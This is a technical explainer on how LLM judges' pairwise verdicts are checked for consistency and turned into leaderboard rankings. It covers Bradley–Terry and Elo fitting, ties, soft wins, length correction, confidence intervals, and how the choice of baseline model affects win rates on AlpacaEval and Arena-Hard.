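Violations mostly disappear when verdicts are averaged across a benchmark. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models. Smaller mismatches remained, however, and could change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every model with the same opponent.

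### Why reported rates differ so much

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, about eight times GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate. But the *ELSPR* rate is the share of answers in an intransitive group, not the share of triples that are intransitive. An answer belongs to such a group if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to other answers and back.

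If a judge puts seven answers in perfect order but declares a tie between the best and the worst, a chain connects every answer to every other, so Yu and colleagues' rate is 100%. Only five of the 35 possible triples (14%) contain a violation.

*TrustJudge* uses a different unit, the share of groups of four answers that contain at least one violation, which was 11.7% for GPT-4o. Each group contains four triples, so the rate per triple must have been at least 2.9%, which is much closer to the figures for GPT-4-Turbo. Most of the violations involved ties. Combining the probabilities from both orders reduced the share of groups with a violation to 2.8%.

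Feng and colleagues count the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat needed an average of 6.70 changes among the 30 verdicts on each question. When a pair gets conflicting verdicts in its two presentation orders, at least one of those verdicts has to change. With 43.6% of the 15 pairs inconsistent, this alone requires an average of 6.54 changes. Very little circularity is therefore left once the conflicting verdicts are reconciled in the most favourable way, so the inconsistency rate and the number of changes largely measure the same problem.

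Circular verdicts can also pass from one judge to another through training. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max. To remove the verdicts that caused violations, they ordered the answers in each intransitive group by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that conflicted with that order, about 20% of the data. Training on the remaining verdicts lowered the smaller judge's violation rate from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random 20% didn't have this effect. But the targeted removal raised agreement with people only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

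### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge can also be consistent within each format but give conflicting results between formats. *TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflict with its direct comparison of them. On a five-point scale, the conflict rate was 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B and 27.95% for GPT-4o.

The conflict rate includes pairs in which the lower-scoring answer won the comparison, which most people would call a contradiction. It also includes pairs with equal scores and a clear winner, and pairs with different scores and a tied comparison. Equal scores may only mean that the scale is too coarse to separate the answers. Using the weighted mean on a 100-point scale lowered the rate to 14.89% for Llama but only to 22.60% for GPT-4o. *TrustJudge* doesn't report how many of the remaining conflicts involve opposite winners. Finer scores can also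 create conflicts, since two answers that tie in a comparison will rarely have exactly equal means.

A judge's scores and comparisons conflict more often when answers are similar. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons on 77.7% of pairs in the easy set and 41.5% in the hard set. A judge can also make stable comparisons and still give scores that contradict them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge when answers swapped places, but its scores agreed with its comparisons on 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones.

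### The argument that close pairs matter less

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about these inconsistencies. Most of them occur between answers of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm to a ranking. In their view, a judge that is inconsistent on close pairs but reliable when the quality gap is large can still produce a good ranking.

This argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap in strength between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that the stronger one wins. Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the verdicts, by the same amount as that gap.

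If the gap between two items is 0.1, the two possible verdicts have probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, and reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1. If the gap is 3, the probabilities are 95.3% and 4.7%, and the reversal changes the log-likelihood by 3. Under the model, a flip is therefore expected for a close pair but is strong evidence of an error for a distant one.

This measures how surprising a flip is, but not how much it damages the ranking. When every answer is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by their number of wins, and each reversed verdict moves one win from one answer to another. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose a judge compares every pair among seven answers and gets six of the 21 verdicts wrong. The table lists the answers from best to worst, with the number of wins for each.

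| Errors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All six neighbouring pairs | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The six most distant pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two judges are each right on 71% of pairs, but one misjudges neighbouring answers and the other misjudges distant pairs. With the first judge, each middle answer loses a win against the answer below it but gains one against the answer above, so the order survives except for ties at the two ends. With the second, the good answers only lose wins and the bad ones only gain them, so the ranking disappears.

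Brocai and Becker found the same effect in a simulation where every judge agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs. The ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on distant pairs. The effect was smaller when they simulated judges with higher agreement.

### Evidence from reading passages and essays

Brocai and Becker then tested six judges on 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for difficulty and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places, for roughly the closest quarter of pairs and the most distant quarter. "Ranking" is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

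| Judge | Passages: close | Passages: distant | Passages: ranking | Essays: close | Essays: distant | Essays: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 | 74% | 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 | 62% | 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 | 65% | 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 | 77% | 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 | 19% | 53% | 0.668 |
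| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 | 78% | 95% | 0.735 |

Gemma-3-4B is the clearest example. On the reading passages, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of all pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking was not significantly worse. When its verdict depended on position, the two opposite verdicts counted as a tie, and its consistent verdicts on widely separated passages were enough to recover much of the ranking.

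Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, the only statistically significant correlation among the five measures. The correlation was 0.25 for consistency on close pairs, 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and −0.61 for the rate of intransitive triples. No judge produced a complete cycle, and nearly all intransitive triples involved ties.

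### Where the argument may fail

Twelve data points are too few to dismiss the other measures. Brocai and Becker corrected their significance tests because they tried five measures. Without that correction, the p-values would be about 0.04 for intransitivity and 0.07 for overall consistency, so both may well be related to ranking accuracy. The result for distant pairs is more convincing because it appears in each text collection separately.

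Both collections also come from education, and their texts vary widely in quality or difficulty. On a leaderboard of leading models, most pairs may be close, and there may be few distant pairs to keep the ranking stable. The same is true when a developer uses a judge to pick the best of several answers from one model, which is the case Feng and colleagues' hard set represents. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder. They tested only small judges because larger ones did too well on these texts to show the effect.

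Errors on close pairs cancel out only if they don't consistently favour the same answers. In the seven-answer example, each middle answer gained as many wins as it lost. If the judge instead picked the longer answer in every close pair, long answers would rise in the ranking and short ones would fall. Swapping the order of the two answers wouldn't expose this bias, because the judge would choose the longer one both times.

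Measuring consistency on distant pairs also requires knowing which pairs are distant. Brocai and Becker used human ratings for this, but the main attraction of a consistency test is that it doesn't need human labels. An alternative without them is to compare answers from models of very unequal strength, as in Feng and colleagues' easy set. Across their 13 judges, inconsistency on that set had a correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. That error rate measures accuracy on pairs, not the quality of a ranking, and stronger judges may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. But the correlation suggests that swapping the order of clearly unequal answers can help identify a weak judge before anyone collects human labels.

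## Turning pairwise verdicts into one ranking

A pairwise benchmark produces a table of how often each model beat each of the others. If every pair meets equally often, counting wins is enough to rank the models. If some pairs meet more often than others, or never meet, a model's win total depends partly on which opponents it faced, so researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to adjust for this.

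### Fitting a table of three models

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on 100 prompts per pair:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 |
| B and C | 70 | 30 |
| A and C | 75 | 25 |

No set of strengths exactly fits these win rates, which come from an earlier example. The maximum likelihood strengths are the ones that make the whole table most probable. They are the strengths at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 145 for A, 100 for B and 55 for C.

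The calculation is easier with γ = e^strength, since A's chance of beating B is then γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). The condition for A is:

145 = 100γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B) + 100γ_A/(γ_A + γ_C)

Dividing both sides by everything that multiplies γ_A gives a rule for improving a guess:

new γ_A = 145 / [100/(γ_A + γ_B) + 100/(γ_A + γ_C)]

The rules for B and C have the same form. If every γ starts at 1, the first round gives A a value of 145/(50 + 50) = 1.45. The table shows later rounds, rescaled each time so that B stays at 1.

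| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Final | 1.94 | 1 | 0.52 |

Taking logarithms gives strengths of 0.66, 0 and −0.66. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 66% of the time, B beats C 66% and A beats C 79%, a compromise between the three observed rates. A's predicted total is 66 + 79 = 145, as required.

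### Why strengths have no zero and need connected comparisons

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so strengths of 10.66, 10 and 9.34 would fit equally well. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two common conventions: making the strengths add up to zero, or fixing one item's strength at zero. Leaderboards often multiply strengths by about 174 and add a constant such as 1,000 to match the scale of chess ratings. On that scale, A would be 115 points above B.

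The comparisons also have to link all the models. If A and B are compared only with each other, and so are C and D, the data can't show which pair is better. Linking the models isn't always enough. If A and B each sometimes beat the other, as do C and D, but A and B always beat C and D, a larger gap between the two pairs always fits the results better, so no finite solution exists. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) uses a 1957 result that a unique solution exists if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other.

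Precision also depends on which pairs are compared and how often. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved a bound on the error in the gap between two items that depends partly on their "effective resistance", a quantity from electrical circuits. If each comparison is a wire, the resistance between two items is low when many wires and many separate routes connect them. Suppose models A, B and C are about equally strong. With 100 direct comparisons between A and B, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of 0.20. If A and B are each compared with C 100 times but never with each other, the standard error is 0.28. Using all 300 comparisons lowers it to 0.16, because the indirect route through C adds information.

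### Win counts and Elo

Raw win rates don't account for the strength of the opponents. Suppose A beats B in 24 of 40 comparisons, B beats C in 128 of 160, and A never meets C. B has the higher win rate, 72% against A's 60%, but most of its wins came against C, the weakest model. The Bradley–Terry model places A 0.41 log-odds above B and B 1.39 above C, and predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time.

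Elo ratings, designed for chess, use the same curve but change after every comparison. If p is A's predicted chance of winning and S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie), the update is:

new rating = old rating + K(S − p)

K controls how much each comparison changes the Elo ratings. With K = 32 and equal starting ratings, a model that wins ten comparisons and then loses ten ends up about 130 points below its opponent, even though each has won ten times. If the losses come first, it ends up about 130 points above. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for a chess player whose form changes, but the order of verdicts in a batch is arbitrary. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once and rates the two models equal. "Elo" on a leaderboard can mean either method, because some researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model and report the strengths on the Elo scale.

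*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) compared aggregation methods on five benchmarks with known answers, using gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The table converts the paper's Kendall correlations into the number of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order. TrueSkill is an extension of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

| Benchmark | Pairs of models | Win rate | Bradley–Terry | Elo | TrueSkill |
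|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| SimpleQA | 55 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| GSM8K | 351 | 25 | 26 | 48 | 35 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 78 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 595 | 54 | 52 | 82 | 64 |

The Bradley–Terry model had the best average correlation, but it beat simple win rates by only two pairs in total. Such a small gap is unsurprising because the researchers either compared nearly every pair or chose pairs at random, so every model faced similar opponents. Elo's extra errors came mostly from GSM8K. For ranking research papers, *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) also found plain maximum likelihood best overall, ahead of graph-based, Thurstone and Bayesian alternatives.

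Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results with human votes in *Ranking Unraveled*. In 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes covering 57 models, they looked for triples in which model A won most of its votes against model B, and B won most of its votes against model C. Bradley–Terry ranked 77% of these triples in that order, compared with 68% for Elo. But Elo predicted held-out votes better, with an F1 score of 0.90 compared with 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. On a smaller dataset with evenly matched numbers of votes, all the methods predicted about equally well.

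Elo's better predictions are surprising, since both methods use the same curve and the Bradley–Terry strengths are the ones that best fit the training votes. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to lopsided records, such as one model's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Ties may also matter, because their Elo formula counts a tie as half a win while their Bradley–Terry formula includes only wins. They still recommend against Elo because its results depended heavily on K, and two runs that each reshuffled the votes 10,000 times put the same two models in different orders. For large, uneven datasets they prefer Glicko, another relative of Elo, which adjusts ratings more cautiously when a model has few comparisons.

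### Ties and soft wins

The basic model has no place for ties. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the usual solution, half a win for each side. This treats 100 ties in the same way as 50 wins and 50 losses. Extended models, such as Davidson's of 1970, give ties their own probability:

P(tie) = ν√(γ_A γ_B) / (γ_A + γ_B + ν√(γ_A γ_B))

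The fit estimates ν, which describes how readily the judge declares ties. If ν is 1, two equal models tie a third of the time, while models with odds of 9 to 1 tie 23% of the time. A tie therefore counts as evidence that two models are close, which suits real ties but not the "ties" produced by verdicts that flip with answer order.

Soft wins score each comparison with the judge's probability that a model wins, while hard wins use 0 or 1. Suppose the judge gives A a 55% chance of beating B on two prompts and a 5% chance on a third. Hard wins put A ahead by 2 to 1, but soft wins put B ahead by 1.85 to 1.15. In their study of intransitive verdicts, Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo and found that soft wins matched Chatbot Arena best, though by a tiny margin. Their correlations imply that soft wins put 30 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 32 for hard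 wins.

Soft wins can also make a ranking worse. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open judges on SummEval's summaries. The table shows some of their Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over four qualities.

| Judge | Hard wins | Soft wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.450 | 0.453 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.446 | 0.424 |
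| DeepSeek-7B | 0.361 | 0.332 |
| All eight combined | 0.473 | 0.494 |

Hard wins did better for six of the eight judges. Both methods give the same order when a judge's probabilities fit a single set of strengths. Otherwise, the soft fit gives a confident mistake more weight than a hesitant one, while the hard fit uses only which item won. Judges with more circular verdicts generally gained more from hard wins, though Mistral-7B was an exception. Combining the judges averaged out much of the noise and made soft wins the better choice.

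Qian and colleagues report large gains from using the Bradley–Terry model instead of simply averaging each summary's probabilities, such as 0.453 against 0.361 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains probably arose because they corrected for answer order before fitting the model, whereas their formula for the plain average seems to use only the prompts in which a summary came first. They credit the model itself, but it can't be the reason, because they compared every pair, and in that case a soft fit always ranks items by their average probability.

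Their own method, BT-σ, adds a reliability term for each judge. Judge k's chance of choosing A over B becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)/σₖ)

With a gap of 1, a judge with σ = 1 chooses A 73% of the time and a judge with σ = 4 only 56%. The fit estimates each σ from the verdicts alone, and judges with fewer cycles tended to get lower values. Estimating σ for each judge raised the combined correlation from 0.494 to 0.505, almost exactly what Gemma-2-9B achieved by itself. The method is still useful to someone who has no human labels and so doesn't know which judge is best. But it gives more weight to consistent judges, so if most of the judges prefer long answers, the final ranking will be biased toward long answers too.

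### Adding length and formatting to the model

Researchers can estimate a judge's taste for length or formatting in the same fit. Remeli and Hardt recorded each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists, along with whether it came from the judge's own model family. If x is the difference between two answers on these features, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w·x))

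The fit estimates the weights w together with the strengths. If an extra 100 words add 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, a model whose answer is 200 words longer has a 65% chance of beating an equally strong model. The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Correcting for length works only if each model's answers vary in length. If model A's answers are always 200 words longer than model B's, we can't tell from their comparisons alone whether A wins because it is better or because it is wordier. The correction can also remove credit for real quality when the extra words are useful.

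The benefit of the correction depends on the task and the target. Remeli and Hardt found only modest improvements on benchmarks with known answers. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, Xu and colleagues raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.854 to 0.964 by correcting for length. Part of that gain was to be expected, because they compared their ranking with a version of the leaderboard that was also adjusted for style.

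### Confidence intervals and repeated prompts

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty in the strengths with the bootstrap. From a benchmark of 500 prompts, the researcher draws 500 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the strengths. After perhaps 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the estimates for each strength gives its 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, the researcher should use the interval for the difference between their strengths, because each strength on its own depends on where the zero is set.

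Resampling to estimate uncertainty should draw whole prompts, not single verdicts. The basic model assumes that verdicts are independent, but when 20 models answer the same prompt, one bad answer can lose up to 19 comparisons. Repeated calls also violate this assumption. Suppose a judge compares two equal models on 100 prompts, ten times each, and always repeats its verdict. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the win rate. The true margin is about 10 points, because only 100 of the verdicts are independent.

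A narrow interval also accounts only for random error, not for a bias that the judge shows on every prompt. Daynauth and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee how a model will perform against opponents it hasn't faced.

### Judging fewer pairs

The simplest way to save calls is to judge a random subset of the pairs. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* on SummEval, where judging every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 calls. The table shows, in hundredths, how far the Spearman correlation with human ratings fell when they used only 48 calls.

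| Judge | Win rate | Bradley–Terry, hard wins | Bradley–Terry, soft wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 8.5 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| FlanT5-3B | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| FlanT5-11B | 8.8 | 6.6 | 2.0 |

With soft wins, four of the five judges lost no more than 0.02 after an 80% cut in calls. Soft wins help more with fewer comparisons than with a full set because each verdict has to provide more of the information. In larger collections of several hundred to about a thousand texts, the soft fit lost only 0.008 on average when comparisons fell from 50 per text to five, while average probabilities lost 0.025. All these judges are old and small, so newer ones may lose different amounts.

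Choosing the pairs carefully helps a little more. At each step, Liusie and colleagues chose the pair whose gap was most uncertain given the comparisons already chosen, which is the pair with the highest effective resistance. This raised the soft fit's correlation by 0.005 to 0.008 at 48 calls, but the advantage faded with more comparisons.

They also tried judging each pair in only one order and adding a constant to the fit to correct for position bias. Llama2-7B gave the first text an average 78% chance of winning, which gives a constant of 1.27 in log-odds. With this correction, judging one order did about as well as judging both orders for the same number of calls, and sometimes better when calls were few.

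Sorting needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but one wrong verdict can cause a large error. A binary search takes four comparisons to insert a new answer into a ranked list of 15. It compares the new answer with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the first verdict is wrong, the answer ends up in the wrong half of the list. If each verdict independently has an 85% chance of being right, all four are right about 52% of the time. Liusie and colleagues discuss sorting methods but didn't test them against random subsets of pairs, so their results can't show which approach loses more accuracy.

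### A Swiss-style tournament

The scheme that Xu and colleagues call SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking) resembles a binary search but can recover from early mistakes. It places a new model on a leaderboard as follows:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model on every prompt.
2. Refit the Bradley–Terry strengths.
3. Compare the new model with the one closest to it in strength that it hasn't yet met.
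4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models.

Adding the 20th model to a leaderboard takes five of these model-level comparisons instead of 19, and adding the 100th takes seven instead of 99. Building a 20-model leaderboard from scratch takes 65 instead of 190. Each comparison covers all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, so one bad verdict has little effect on its result, and refitting the strengths can correct a misleading early result.

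Xu and colleagues tested the scheme on random groups of models, with 2,000 trials for each group size. They say its correlation with Chatbot Arena is nearly identical to that of a full tournament. They plot both curves but don't give a figure for the difference.

Closely matched pairs give the most information if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but the scheme makes most of its calls on these pairs, where the judge is least reliable. Adaptive pairing can also exaggerate the spread of the estimated strengths, as it did in the school studies, though using hundreds of prompts per match reduces the effect of chance.

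### When the model's assumptions fail

A Bradley–Terry model describes 20 AI models with 19 independent numbers, although there are 190 win rates between them. It can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 times out of 100, it gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

The ranking can then depend on which models take part. Suppose a developer adds a near-copy of C that gets the same results as C against A and B, and wins half its comparisons with C. B now has 160 wins, C and its copy have 150 each, and A has 140. The order becomes B, C, A, although none of the original results changed.

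The problem has so far looked mild among leading models. In the tournament that Xu and colleagues ran, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, and it won 72%. A true cycle between whole models appeared only when the researchers kept one call per comparison, with the answers in random order, instead of averaging several calls over both orders. Averaging can therefore remove some cycles before anyone fits a ranking model.

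Bias that varies from pair to pair is harder to correct. A single constant for position bias gives the first answer the same advantage in every pair, so it can't correct for the bias of a judge like GPT-5.4-mini, which changed direction between reading passages and essays.

Judging both orders handles position bias separately for each pair, but it can shrink the estimated gaps between items. Suppose A is 0.5 log-odds stronger than B, and appearing first adds 1.27 to an item's strength. A then wins 85% of the time when it comes first and 32% when it comes second. The average of 59% implies a gap of about 0.35, not 0.5. If position bias is stronger for close pairs than for distant ones, the gaps in close pairs shrink more.

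Comparing predicted win rates with observed ones can expose cycles and many biases that vary between pairs, but not a bias that helps one model equally against every opponent. If a judge's preference for one model's style adds 0.3 to that model's log-odds of winning in every comparison, the fit raises the model's estimated strength by 0.3, and the bias creates no mismatch between predicted and observed win rates.

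## Win rates against a fixed comparison model

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each model with a single baseline, rather than with every other model, and rank the models by their win rates against it. For 20 models, including the baseline, on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, this takes 15,295 comparisons instead of 152,950, and each new model adds only 805.

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the new model's answer to the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, which was built from 500 difficult prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. Its baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt and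 then grades its preference between the two models' answers on a five-level scale, once in each order. Evaluating a model this way takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

A win rate is relative to the comparison model, though it looks like a mark out of 100. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a win rate of 15.8%, which means that the judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about one time in six. The same answers would have had a higher win rate against a weaker baseline.

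### How two models can change places

Suppose a benchmark has 60 coding prompts and 40 writing prompts, and the judge always picks the better answer. The table gives the quality of four models' answers and their win rates against two possible baselines, R and S.

| Model | Coding | Writing | Win rate against R | Win rate against S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
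| R | 7 | 3 | – | 60% |
| S | 5 | 5 | 40% | – |

P's win rate is far above Q's when R is the baseline and far below it when S is. The judge made no mistakes, and its verdicts on each prompt are consistent with a single ranking of the models. The overall results contain no cycle either, since P beats the other three, R beats Q and S, and Q beats S. The rankings differ because a win rate measures how often a model beats the baseline, not by how much. Q is slightly better than S at everything, while P is much better than S at coding and slightly worse at writing. In a direct comparison, P would beat Q on 60% of prompts.

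Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this in their tournament of 20 models, where the overall win rates contained no cycles. They ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same place in every ranking, and on average two rankings gave 61% of the models the same place. These figures understate the rankings' stability, because each swap of neighbours changes the places of two models. Four separate swaps would move eight of the 20 models but reverse the order of only four of the 190 pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to intransitive verdicts, but models with different strengths can also change places when no verdicts are intransitive, as P and Q do.

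They then compared both AlpacaEval's rankings and their own all-pairs rankings with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted leaderboard. The last column converts Kendall's tau into the number of pairs in the wrong order.

| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| All pairs | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
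| All pairs, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Comparing all pairs corrected four or five pairs of models, while adjusting for length corrected 17 or 18 and needed no extra calls. Some of the gain from comparing all pairs may come from more careful judging, because Xu and colleagues averaged four calls per comparison and AlpacaEval makes only one.

### What makes a baseline informative

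A baseline that is much stronger or weaker than the other models makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose one model is 0.5 log-odds stronger than another, so it would win 62% of their direct comparisons. The table shows both models' win rates against three baselines on 500 prompts, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| Baseline's strength | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in standard errors |
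|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the weaker model | 50.0% | 62.2% | 3.9 |
| 2 log-odds higher | 11.9% | 18.2% | 2.8 |
| 4 log-odds higher | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.2 |

With the strongest baseline, the gap between the two models could easily be chance. A very weak baseline causes the same problem near 100%.

Small models have win rates near zero on Arena-Hard's second version, which compares answers with o3-mini on hard prompts and with Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models in *JudgeArena*, a software package for running several such benchmarks with the same judge. The five weakest had win rates of 1% to 24% on the first version but only 0% to 4% on the second. The second version also has different prompts, so its stronger comparison models may explain only part of the drop.

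A baseline of middling strength works best because it separates the most pairs of models. If 10 of 20 models beat the baseline on a prompt and 10 lose, that prompt separates 100 of the 190 pairs. If only two models beat it, the prompt separates 36 pairs, and if all lose, it separates none.

### A test of 22 baselines

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They then used each model in turn as the baseline. The table shows some results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. A prompt is informative about two models if the judge's verdict against the baseline differs between them. The second column shows how many prompts are informative, averaged over all pairs.

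| Baseline | Informative prompts | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3-mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | – | 0.901 | 0.480 |

The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and using it as the baseline ordered 21 of the 231 model pairs differently from the full comparison. Using Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, ordered only five pairs differently. Weak baselines such as Llama 4 Maverick did almost as badly as o3.

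Comparing all pairs has less of an advantage when the rankings are checked against human votes. The all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.495 with Chatbot Arena, hardly better than the average of 0.480 across the 22 baselines, although it took 11 times as many comparisons. Six of the baselines had a higher tau than the all-pairs ranking. Avoiding a bad baseline therefore mattered much more here than comparing every pair.

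Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best baselines, producing rankings that had a tau of 0.964 with the all-pairs ranking. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one that AlpacaEval itself uses, was second worst at 0.782. Only Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, did worse (0.600).

They argue that choosing a baseline matters about as much as choosing a judge. The best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their tau with Chatbot Arena, depending on the judge, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. Comparing the best with the worst favours their claim, because the gap will tend to be wider among 22 baselines than among five judges. But the standard deviations are also similar, at 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines and about 0.07 across judges.

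Even with a good baseline, a benchmark may have too few prompts to separate close models. Suppose one model does better on 55% of the prompts where two models' verdicts differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs 617 such prompts. Getting that many takes a benchmark of 1,012 prompts with the most informative baseline, or 1,372 with o3 as the baseline. Arena-Hard has 750. If the better model won on 60% of the differing prompts instead, 251 prompts in total would be enough with the most informative baseline, and 341 with o3.

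Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 models' scores against the original GPT-4 baseline. The models in third, fourth and fifth place score 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714. The gap between third and fifth is equivalent to only one prompt out of 500.

Using several baselines is a compromise between using one baseline and comparing all pairs. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) suggests that varied opponents may be one reason Chatbot Arena's confidence intervals are so narrow, though Chatbot Arena also has far more votes. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, adding baselines brought the ranking closer to the all-pairs ranking. But a single randomly chosen baseline already had an average tau of 0.92, so replacing o3 with a random model would help more than adding more baselines to a random one.

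They advise against using a common baseline unless one is needed. With three models, comparing all three pairs takes as many calls as comparing each model with an outside baseline. Someone testing a new training method can compare it directly with the method it is meant to improve. For a full leaderboard, they recommend a mid-level baseline and a short trial first. In their tests, ten prompts and three models were enough to estimate how informative each baseline was, and the estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results.

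### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's original win rates strongly rewarded long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. Their length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it assumes that:

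log-odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ

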